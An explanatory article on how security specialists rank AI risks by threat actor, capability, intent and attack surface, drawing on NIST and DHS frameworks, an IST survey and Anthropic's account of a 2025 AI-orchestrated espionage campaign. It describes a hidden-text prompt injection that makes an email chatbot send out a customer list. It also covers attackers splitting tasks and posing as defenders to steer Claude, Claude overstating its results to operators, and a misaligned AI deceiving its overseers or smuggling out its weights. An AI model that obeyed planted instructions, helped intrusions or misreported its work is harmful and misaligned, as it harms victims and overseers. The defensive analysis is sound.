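# How security specialists rank AI risks by threat actor, capability, intent and attack surface

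## How security specialists assess a threat

Threat assessment is the practice of judging who might deliberately cause harm, whether they are able to, and what they want. Intelligence services use it to judge rival states and terrorist groups, and network defenders use a version of it daily. Cybersecurity and national-security specialists have also applied it to artificial intelligence. It inclines them to focus on harm that someone causes deliberately, such as a criminal using an AI system to break into a hospital's network, or a foreign service copying an AI company's most capable model. Engineers who study accidents start with the ways a system can fail when nobody intends harm. Other researchers start with AI systems whose aims diverge from those of their developers, or with rivalry that makes companies and states less careful.

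Most of the specialists' vocabulary is older than modern AI, and several of its words change meaning from one profession to the next.

### Capability, intent and the risk formulas

The best-known formula in the field dates from the Cold War. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published an article on disarmament, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", in which he wrote:

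threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, identifies Singer's article as the apparent source of a rule that defence analysts still use. A threat actor, or adversary, is any person, group or state that deliberately tries to cause harm or gain illicit access. Capability is what a threat actor can do, given its skill, money, tools and access. Intent is what it wants to do, and to whom. Singer's formula uses estimated capability and estimated intent, so it describes how dangerous a rival looks to an observer, who may be wrong about both.

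Because the two factors are multiplied rather than added, the perceived threat falls to zero if either factor does, however large the other is. Singer was looking for a way out of the arms race, and he concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. Greenhough points out that the Soviet threat eventually disappeared because the intent did, when the Soviet Union fell. Multiplication can also give a higher score to an actor who is moderate on both factors than to one who is high on one and low on the other. If each factor is scored from 0 to 10, a heavily armed state with little hostility might score 9 × 1 = 9, and a very hostile group with few weapons 1 × 9 = 9, while a moderately armed and moderately hostile group scores 5 × 5 = 25. *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assesment on Terrorism-Based Threats* describes Singer's pairing as the traditional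 approach of intelligence agencies to both states and terrorists.

Singer's formula leaves out the target. A well-armed enemy is a smaller problem for a guarded site than for an open one, and an attack on a bakery costs less than an attack on a power station. The formula that US homeland security adopted in the 2000s takes account of both:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

O'Neil and Rollins (2007), in *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology*, a report for the US Congress, trace how officials came to calculate risk by multiplication when allocating counterterrorism grants to states and cities. Up to fiscal year 2003, officials equated risk with population. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began adding up scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population, and gave population three times the weight of threat. Under such a sum,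 a crowded city scores high even if nobody is plotting against it. In fiscal year 2006 the department switched from adding to multiplying.

In this product, threat is the likelihood that someone attacks. Vulnerability, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), is the conditional probability that protection fails, which for a deliberate attack means the chance that an attempt succeeds. Consequence is the damage that follows. Suppose a firm puts the chance of an attempted break-in this year at 1 in 10, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 3 in 10, and the loss from a success at $2 million. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × $2 million, or $60,000. Halving any of the three factors halves the risk, so the firm can compare the price of deterring attackers with the price of better locks or better backups. Singer's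 two factors are part of the threat term. When DHS rated the threat to particular assets in 2006, it looked at strategic intent and capabilities, along with "chatter" and the attractiveness of the target.

For fiscal year 2007, O'Neil and Rollins report, DHS could not tell one community's vulnerability from another's, so it set vulnerability to one everywhere and calculated risk as threat times consequence. The National Research Council considered the framework appropriate for breaking a risk into parts, but outside natural disasters it found no DHS method fit to support decisions, because the methods' validity and reliability were untested. Multiplication can produce a risk of zero, which suited Singer's argument. But DHS security advisers in 2010 thought it wrong to assign any site zero risk, according to Whitfield, Buehring and Bassett in *GRiP*, a proposal for combining the three terms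 differently. Attackers also adapt to defences, so a change in one factor can change the others.

### Attack surface and threat model

Two more terms describe where and how an attacker gets in. Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot connected to their email. The chatbot can read the inbox, search the company's shared files and send replies.

The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could enter a system, manipulate it or extract something from it. Here it includes the chat window, every incoming message and attachment, the shared files, the employees' passwords and the link to the firm that supplies the model. The attack surface grew when the company connected the inbox, even though the model didn't change. Strangers couldn't easily send text to the chatbot before, but now anyone with an employee's email address could.

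A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how and why. An entry for the chatbot might describe a criminal who wants to steal the customer list and sell it. She sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the list and forward it to her. When the employee asks the chatbot to summarise the morning's mail, the model receives the hidden instruction in the same stream of text as the employee's request, treats it as one more instruction, and sends the list.

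Specialists call this trick prompt injection. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) analyse such security problems as the meeting of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. In the example, the asset is the customer list, the adversary is the criminal, and the vulnerability is the model's failure to tell an employee's instructions from a stranger's. The general pattern is much older than chatbots. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already lists attacks in which an adversary uses a permitted flow of information, such as email, to compromise internal systems and carry data out.

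NIST advises organisations to write such attacks out as scenarios, with the events in order, because some weaknesses become exploitable only after an attacker has used others. The chatbot's access to the customer files does no harm by itself, but an attacker could use it to steal them if the chatbot also has an open inbox and permission to send mail. Once the company has written down the sequence, it can choose where to interrupt it, for instance by making an employee approve every message that leaves the company. It can also compare scenarios. The criminal needs little skill and many people share her motive, so a security team would probably rank her above a foreign intelligence service that bribes a technician, unless the company holds something that service wants.

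### Safety and security

Now suppose the chatbot gives the customer list to an outsider because it confuses two people with similar names. The company has lost the same data, but there is no attacker. Lin and colleagues use intent to separate the two cases. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

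They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares the results. In a toy version the rule is to add up the digits. Alice writes "pay 100" and attaches 1. If noise turns the message into "pay 700", Bob's sum comes to 7, and he knows that something went wrong. (Real checksums use better rules and catch far more errors.)

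Then Eve gains control of the line. She changes the message to "pay 900" and attaches the new checksum, 9, so Bob's check passes. A more complex public rule would not help, since Eve can follow any rule that Bob can. Alice needs a message authentication code, a tag computed from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but she cannot produce the matching tag without the key.

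The checksum works against noise because random changes to a message are unlikely to satisfy the rule. Eve knows the rule and wants her changes to pass the test. For the same reason, a chatbot's record of misdirecting only one email in a million during ordinary use offers little reassurance about how it will handle an email that someone has spent a week writing to fool it.

The line between safety and security is less clear in practice than in the example. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, the takeover is a security breach and the crash is a safety failure. Attackers can also exploit a predictable bias, which Lin and colleagues count as a safety flaw. Not everyone uses the terms as they do. As they note, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use among the concerns of AI safety. They propose their definitions to clarify a vocabulary that two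 research communities developed separately.

### Danger without an attacker in security's own standards

Security specialists count accidents and natural events as threats, as well as attackers. Under the DHS lexicon of 2010, which FEMA's *Definitions* page quotes, a "threat" can be a natural occurrence, a person or an action. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and gives the example of a server that goes offline. The cause could be a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power cut.

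NIST sorts the sources of such events into four types and suggests how to rate each:

| Type of source | What it covers | Rated by |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers | Capability, intent, targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes that users and administrators make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
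| Structural | Failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling and power supply | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural and man-made disasters, and outages of outside infrastructure | Range of effects |

NIST rates only adversaries on Singer's pair, capability and intent, and adds a third rating, targeting, which measures how closely an adversary has focused on one victim. Each scale runs from 0 to 10. On targeting, an adversary with no particular target scores 0, and one who persistently pursues specific people and systems scores 10. On intent, which partly measures ambition, an attacker who wants to deface or disrupt computers and does not mind being noticed scores 0, and one who seeks to destroy an organisation's core mission scores 10. For the other three types of threat, an assessor asks how much of the organisation's computing the failure would affect.

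NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and the likelihood of other events on historical records, empirical data or other factors. An organisation may also drop an attack from its list if it can identify no adversary capable of carrying it out, which is sensible when its budget is limited. It can't rule out accidents such as a burst pipe this way, because they don't need an adversary. Whether threat modelling suits AI harms that have no attacker is disputed, but the standards don't require organisations to treat accidents as attacks.

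The word "structural" in the table is easy to misread. NIST uses it for failures such as a disk that wears out or an operating system that crashes, while writers on AI use it for harm that arises from incentives, competition or dependence among many actors, with no single actor at fault.

### Four areas of AI risk

That other meaning appears in a scheme from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, here meaning systems at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four areas of risk by what drives the harm, and in particular by which actor, if any, has bad intent.

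In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving its overseers a convincing answer that it knows is false. Mistakes have no adversary, and the harm comes from the complexity of the world. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. Incentives and culture drive the harm, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented it.

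NIST's list uses the word "adversary" only for people and their organisations, so applying it to an AI system broadens the term. It also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' classification of misaligned objectives as a safety problem, among the failures without malice. Shah and colleagues do not require malice either. They deliberately use "knowingly" in a broad sense that covers a system that has learned an instinctive bias, or one that makes no attempt to hide what it does. The label still affects their defence against misalignment, part of which comes from computer security and treats the AI system as an untrusted insider. The developer restricts the system's access and monitors its actions.

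The four areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that they are exclusive or exhaustive. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The scheme is meant to group dangers that call for similar countermeasures. For misuse, the developer begins with a threat model much like the one for the chatbot. It sets out the kinds of threat actor involved, the AI capabilities they would use, what they would do with them and how much damage would follow.

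The DeepMind researchers identify four areas of risk but work on only two, misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI system's errors as on human ones, and because they judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own remedy, and the remedies tend to involve new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to provide.

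## What security specialists rank highest among AI risks

A survey suggests that security specialists worry most about hostile people, as one would expect of specialists who think in terms of capability and intent. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked 111 American specialists to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two per cent included adversarial misuse, for example AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 per cent.

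Other answers are less consistent with a focus on adversaries. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents who answered questions on nuclear weapons feared an accident more than an attack.

### Who answered the survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025, the funder published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST itself wanted to learn how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against its benefits.

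IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, and some respondents suggested further names. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026 it collected 111 completed surveys, 16 of them through interviews. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. This group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Almost half of the group had served in the Department of Defense and 21 per cent in the intelligence agencies.

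IST used a convenience sample, recruiting people it could reach without trying to represent the whole profession. All respondents were based in the United States, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who think the subject is overblown probably had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, even for $150. All respondents also saw the answer options in the same order, which may have made them more likely to choose options near the top of each list.

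Few of the respondents were cybersecurity specialists. Only 16 per cent gave cybersecurity as an area of expertise, which is about 18 people if the percentage covers the whole sample, while 55 per cent gave technology or technology policy and 35 per cent gave defence. Yet 42 people answered the optional cybersecurity questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe these 42 as mostly cybersecurity experts, which seems to include people whose main field is something else. With 42 respondents, each person's answer changes a result by more than two percentage points.

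### What came out on top

The table shows the highest-ranked answers to five of the questions.

| Question | Who answered | Highest | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats from AI to US national security (share placing each in their top three) | All respondents | Adversarial misuse, 72% | Automated disinformation, 51%; vulnerabilities in AI systems, 39%; humans gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% |
| Risks of military AI (ordered by average rank) | All respondents | Decisions moving faster than human command | Lethal weapons that act without human authorisation; rivals' AI eroding US technological superiority |
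| AI-enabled information operations (top three) | All respondents | Influence campaigns that AI generates and adapts by itself, 60% | Fake intelligence products, 55% |
| AI-enabled cyber capabilities (share rating each a critical risk) | 42 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, 52% | Social engineering, 35%; reconnaissance, 25%; novel attack techniques, 23% |
| Risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems (top three) | 42 | Erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, 62%; automation bias under time pressure, 62% | Limited transparency, 52% |

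The 72 per cent for adversarial misuse counts everyone who ranked it first, second or third, so most respondents may not have considered it the single greatest threat. The category is also so broad that people worried about engineered diseases and people worried about attacks on power stations would both choose it. Disinformation has its own entry, although it usually involves an adversary too. If IST had listed biological and cyber weapons separately, each might have scored closer to disinformation.

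Vulnerabilities in AI systems and people ceding agency to AI tied at 39 per cent, but they are very different problems. The vulnerabilities are part of the attack surface, as when a chatbot obeys a stranger's email, whereas people can cede agency to AI without any attacker. In the comments, respondents described a gradual loss of human oversight, and one worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied".

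Eighty-seven per cent of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6 per cent ranked this among their top three threats, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST suggests that a lack of technical expertise may explain part of the gap. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats and thought others were worse.

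On disinformation, respondents were most concerned about pace. They feared AI systems would create and adjust influence campaigns faster than anyone could counter them, and that fabricated intelligence would mislead leaders in a crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give an example from July 2026, after the survey closed. Google briefly released a tool that let anyone generate false satellite images in Google Earth, and within a day fabricated pictures showed fires on Kharg Island, site of Iran's main oil terminal.

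Propaganda can also enter an AI system through its training data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The lab found that the archive's English-language content from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, grew from 37 items to roughly 40,000 in a year. An operator can stop a chatbot from consulting a propaganda site, but that does not remove anything the model has already learned from the site's articles.

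### Cyberattacks on weak targets

The 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions were most worried about AI that finds flaws in software and turns them into working attacks. Twenty-two of them, or 52 per cent, rated this a critical risk, and 90 per cent rated it critical or high. Much of their concern was that AI could shorten the time attackers need to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. The people who maintain the software would then have less time to write a fix, and the people who run it would have less time to install it.

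Seventy per cent of respondents placed attacks that come faster than defenders can respond among their top three AI-driven cyber challenges. Sixty-eight per cent chose a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers, and 57 per cent chose the volume of attacks. A lower barrier to entry raises the capability of people who already have the intent. A criminal who wanted to break into a hospital's network ten years ago but did not know how may now be able to do it with an AI system. Her score in Singer's formula would then rise because her capability has increased, even though her motives are the same.

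Most respondents expected AI to make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, and were less concerned about new kinds of attack. One wrote, "I don't think AI systems will break security," but predicted that they would be very efficient at exploiting the gaps that most organisations already have. Others thought the greatest risk was to small operators of essential services, such as water systems and rural power companies, which have little money for security.

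Respondents also expected AI to help defenders. Eighty-one per cent said all the defensive capabilities on IST's list were very likely to improve within five years, and 88 per cent expected significant or transformational gains. But 57 per cent expected the balance to favour attackers in the near term. These answers are compatible because better tools protect only the organisations that use them. Every water company has to install a security patch to protect the whole sector, since an attacker needs only one that hasn't. Respondents in *AI and the Future of National Security* say the difficulty lies more in deploying defences at scale than in the technology.

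Only 10 per cent of respondents rated AI-enabled content analysis for automating threats as critical, the lowest share for any capability on the list. Ritika Verma, who led the work on the survey's data, found this surprising. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her as saying that AI models are very good at content analysis and that attackers already use it. This suggests that respondents did not base their ratings only on what attackers are doing today.

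Some of the cyber answers concern failures that may have no attacker. When IST asked about the security risks of interconnected AI systems, respondents most often chose cascading failure, in which a fault in one system spreads to others, whether a hacker or a software error starts it. IST also asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation. The remaining quarter or so were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

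Many security specialists rank theft of model weights near the top, and it came up in the survey's open comments. Several respondents thought that poor basic security would make it easier to steal weights and weapons designs, to manipulate AI systems, and to lose control of them. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive emphasized this point in its account of the survey and described basic security failures as the likely main cause of such problems. That goes somewhat further than the survey, because the point comes from written comments rather than a question that everyone answered.

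### Biological weapons and the skill of the attacker

Only 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons, so each accounts for about four percentage points. Sixty-four per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI would make biological research easier to misuse, compared with 41 per cent for chemistry. One reason they gave was that pathogens can reproduce and spread. Fifty-two per cent thought AI favours attackers in this area, and 12 per cent thought defenders.

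Respondents generally accepted that AI can already help to design pathogens, but disagreed about how much that matters. Some regarded design as the easy part, because an attacker must also grow, store and effectively spread the pathogen. Others warned against assuming that today's limits will last. Respondents also disagreed about whether the most likely threat actor is a small group, whose main obstacle is skill, or a state programme, which has the scale to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The kind of AI help that matters most depends on the actor, because a small group may need step-by-step help in the laboratory, while a state with trained staff may gain more from better designs.

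A third of those who answered said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two to three years. Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that 70 per cent thought AI was already increasing the risk, but that figure combines the two groups. She told the launch event that she was surprised by how much the respondents agreed. Mauro reports that Hopkins encounters less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. People trained in national security may give more weight to what an attacker might want, and laboratory scientists to what an attacker would find difficult, but IST did not put the same questions to laboratory scientists, so its survey cannot confirm this.

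### Nuclear accidents and the speed of war

Specialists focused least on hostile attackers when ranking risks involving nuclear weapons. IST asked 42 people, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to rank the risks of using AI in nuclear weapons systems. Sixty-two per cent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

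In the scenario security specialists feared most, a warning system that uses AI misreads its data during a crisis and reports incoming missiles. The officers on duty have minutes to decide and no reliable way to check the report. They may believe it because the system has usually been right, and recommend a response to an attack that is not happening. Assessing the rival's intent would not reveal this danger, because nobody involved intends a nuclear war.

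An adversary could still be involved. Respondents mentioned spoofed data as a possible trigger, so a hostile group might cause the false warning deliberately. Some also worried that a weaker nuclear state would build a "dead hand" that malfunctioned. Such a system launches automatically if an attack destroys the leadership. The state would have built it out of fear of an adversary, but the launch would still be an accident.

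For military AI in general, the top risk was that AI would speed up operational decisions until human commanders could no longer control them, which 62 per cent of respondents placed in their top three. Rivalry creates this pressure, because if one side's systems can choose a target in seconds, a commander on the other side who waits ten minutes for human approval may lose the weapons she is deciding whether to use. Both sides then have a reason to remove people from the process, even if neither wants to. The risk that a rival's AI would erode US superiority, which more closely fits the picture of a threat from an adversary, came third by average rank.

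Ninety-six per cent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate into war between states. More than half expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

### Ranking a threat and estimating its probability

IST also asked respondents to estimate the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent. A quarter of respondents answered 15 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 75 per cent or more. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or higher.

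This does not contradict the ranking of misuse as the top threat, because a ranking and a probability measure different things. Suppose a respondent is 95 per cent sure that a hostile state will use AI in a major cyberattack within ten years, and expects the attack to cost $10 billion. She gives loss of control a 33 per cent chance. If she ranks threats by likelihood, misuse comes first. If she ranks them by expected cost, the attack comes to $9.5 billion, and loss of control ranks higher if she thinks it would cause more than about $29 billion in damage. She might also put first whichever threat her own agency is supposed to handle. If we know only that she placed misuse in her top three, we can't tell which of these methods she used, or how far apart she thinks the threats are. IST published no probability for adversarial misuse to compare with the 33 per cent.

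The wording of the question also matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write of AI that "operates outside human control", while IST adds in its press release that there would be no way to regain control. An AI agent that escapes its operators for an afternoon fits the first description but not the second. Respondents do not seem to have equated loss of control with disaster. When IST asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, only 26 per cent put it at 10 per cent or higher. Well over half of the sample must therefore have put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent or higher but the chance of a catastrophe on that scale below 10 per cent, even though the catastrophe question covered a longer period.

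Some statements by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) make these results sound more definite than they are. Its press release said that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33 per cent is the median probability respondents gave for that outcome. IST also reports that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Some of them placed the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

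IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, before companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. They could have raised the estimates for loss of control, since no human attacker had ordered the break-ins. They could also have strengthened the concern about cyberattacks, because they showed how well AI agents can carry out such attacks. Verman and Karlen (2026) report in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* that IST has since brought together people from industry, government and research to examine the findings.

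### What other security specialists report

According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the research firm Market Connections polled 105 federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in April 2026. The respondents named faster exploitation of software flaws as the top threat. Seventy-nine per cent were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to accelerate cyberattacks within the next 12 to 18 months, and only 36 per cent were confident that their defences could keep pace.

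Booz Allen's agreement with IST's cyber results is notable because IST's sample leans towards policy, while Booz Allen's consists of people who buy and run defences. But Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it has a commercial interest in the gap it reports. Its question about adversaries is also narrower than IST's survey, and gives little indication of how the same officials would rank a cyberattack against an accident or a gradual loss of human oversight.

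When Booz Allen asked the officials about the AI agents that agencies themselves deploy, their main concern was protecting sensitive or classified data, followed by preventing unauthorised actions and then guarding against manipulation and prompt injection. Unauthorised actions can result from mistakes or misalignment as well as from intruders. Twenty-two per cent of the officials said their organisations had not settled who is responsible when an agent causes a security incident or operational failure.

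Another survey ranked the parts of an AI system that defenders worry about, so it is closer to a ranking of attack surfaces than of threat actors. More than 300 security professionals told Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu how their organisations secure AI. Zeltser writes in *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* that they most often named two worries. One was the data that flows through an AI agent while it works, including prompts, retrieved documents and memory. The other was the agent's identity, meaning the credentials that give it access to tools and files.

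Defenders who worry about these two things can protect a system without knowing who might attack it. They can limit what the office chatbot reads and whom it writes to, which also helps prevent accidental leaks. Yet Zeltser found that the data, the credentials and the software connecting the model to its tools were the parts least likely to have their own security controls.

Official assessments can supplement opinion surveys with cases. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concludes that AI has magnified the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. One emerging trend it lists is AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly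 used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and did not ask for a second proof of identity.

In this case, as IST's respondents feared, AI extended the reach of an unskilled attacker and the targets lacked basic protection. In another case, from June 2026, attackers ran several AI agents in a test laboratory. The agents searched security research for new techniques, tried them against different security products and reported which techniques escaped detection. GAO based both accounts on industry reporting. The cases show that attackers are using AI in the ways the specialists describe, but two cases cannot establish how common such attacks are or whether they do more harm than accidents.

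## The case for ranking AI risks by adversary

Security specialists who put adversaries first base much of their argument on how attackers behave, as well as on case counts. Someone who wants a system to fail will look for an input that breaks it, and for another when the defender fixes that one.

### Looking for the rare failure

At 10,000 emails a day, the office chatbot that misdirects one email in a million makes that mistake about once every 100 days, and the email usually contains nothing an outsider could use. Instead of waiting for such a mistake, a criminal who wants the customer list sets up a similar chatbot, tries thousands of hidden instructions on it, and sends the company only one that worked.

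Repetition alone gives her a large advantage. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which comes to 0.1 per cent for a single attempt, 63 per cent for 1,000 attempts and more than 99 per cent for 5,000.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal and may need far fewer tries, or the filter may recognise a whole family of requests, so repeating them achieves little. Even so, to work out the attacker's chance of success, a defender needs to know how many attempts she can make as well as the filter's average failure rate. Many defences therefore limit the number of attempts. If the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, her chance in this example falls to 2 per cent, but she can get back to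 1,000 attempts by opening 50 accounts.

An attacker also chooses where and when the failure happens. Engineers often guard against accidents with two independent safeguards. If each fails on one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. That calculation no longer holds if a burglar cuts the wires to both alarms on the same night, because the two failures then have a common cause.

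The argument is weaker for very heavily used systems. At a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault occurs 1,000 times a day without anyone looking for it, and some of those faults will cause serious harm.

### Defences that lose their value

Criminals look for another way in when one is blocked, whereas replacing a power company's faulty switches doesn't make the remaining ones fail in new ways. If the office chatbot's owner filters out white text, the criminal can hide her instruction in an attachment or spread it over two emails. A filter that blocked 950 of last year's 1,000 known attacks may do much worse this year, because attackers have noticed what it blocks and stopped sending it. In GAO's case of June 2026, attackers automated this process by using AI agents to try techniques against security products.

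Past records are therefore a better guide to accidents than to attacks. If a company has never suffered a serious break-in, its defences may be good, or nobody skilled may have tried. The difference matters once the company has something worth stealing. Numerical models of cyberattack must also allow for these reactions, which makes them harder to build than models of equipment failure.

Because attackers respond to circumstances, defenders can also influence their behavior. Police can arrest criminals and governments can threaten hostile states, but deterrence has no effect on accidents such as burst pipes. A fix that only makes an attack twice as hard may be enough to send the attacker elsewhere. If the attacker then targets another firm, society gains less than the company that made the fix. Attackers' ability to adapt is a good reason to keep spending on security after a problem appears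 solved, but it doesn't show whether attackers or accidents cause greater losses.

### Claims that someone can check

A claim that specifies the attacker and the task is much easier to test than a general one like "AI could help terrorists." Suppose the claim is that a small group with no laboratory training could use a chatbot to complete a procedure it otherwise couldn't. Researchers can recruit untrained volunteers, give half the chatbot and half an ordinary search engine, and compare how many complete a harmless version of the procedure. The difference measures uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that comes from using AI. If the volunteers with the chatbot do no better, the threat deserves a lower rank, at least until a better model appears.

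Describing the route an attacker would take also suggests a defence. If the chatbot helps the volunteers most when they choose which materials to order, the developer can train the model to refuse those questions, and suppliers can check their customers. Without a description of the route, a government that fears AI-assisted terrorism has little basis for deciding what to fund.

A test of this kind measures capability, so the assessor still has to judge intent by other means. Assessors may also rank dangers by how easily they can test them. A slow loss of human skill may be very harmful even though nobody can reproduce it in a two-week laboratory test. Accidents can also have precise, checkable scenarios, since an engineer can specify which sensor fails and what the software does next.

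### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers already use AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. On 13 November it announced that it had disrupted a spying operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state.

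The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Human operators chose the targets. They then handed most of the work to Claude through software that divided each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. They also told Claude that it was carrying out defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm.

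Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

In Singer's terms, the group already had the intent, and AI added to its capability, mostly by supplying labour. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle have run five to ten times as many operations. The way the group tricked Claude also illustrates the argument about adaptation. The attackers posed as legitimate cybersecurity customers. Cybersecurity firms send very similar requests for legitimate reasons, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders.

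Critics disputed how much of this was new and how much Claude had done alone. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures), which other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders and check its account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

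Anthropic had itself reported that Claude's reports to the operators often overstated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them. This supports some of the scepticism. The group also relied largely on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. Only Anthropic could see the full logs, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution to China or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. These criticisms do much less to weaken the simpler claim that a hostile group used a commercial AI model against real organisations.

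Anthropic also did not regard the case as a freak event. It had been tracking real attacks, and had found in evaluations that cyber capabilities doubled in six months. It has kept publishing such cases. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, attaches 37 group labels to the misuse report that Anthropic issued in September 2026. Those labels partly reflect where Anthropic looks, since it employs a team to investigate misuse, and a company that searches hard for attackers will find more of them.

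### Why stolen weights fit the method so well

Theft of model weights probably suits the specialists' method better than any other danger on their lists, because the asset is a set of computer files and the people who want it are easy to imagine. A company can leak the weights by accident, for example by publishing them to the wrong server, but a copy usually does serious harm only when someone hostile obtains it.

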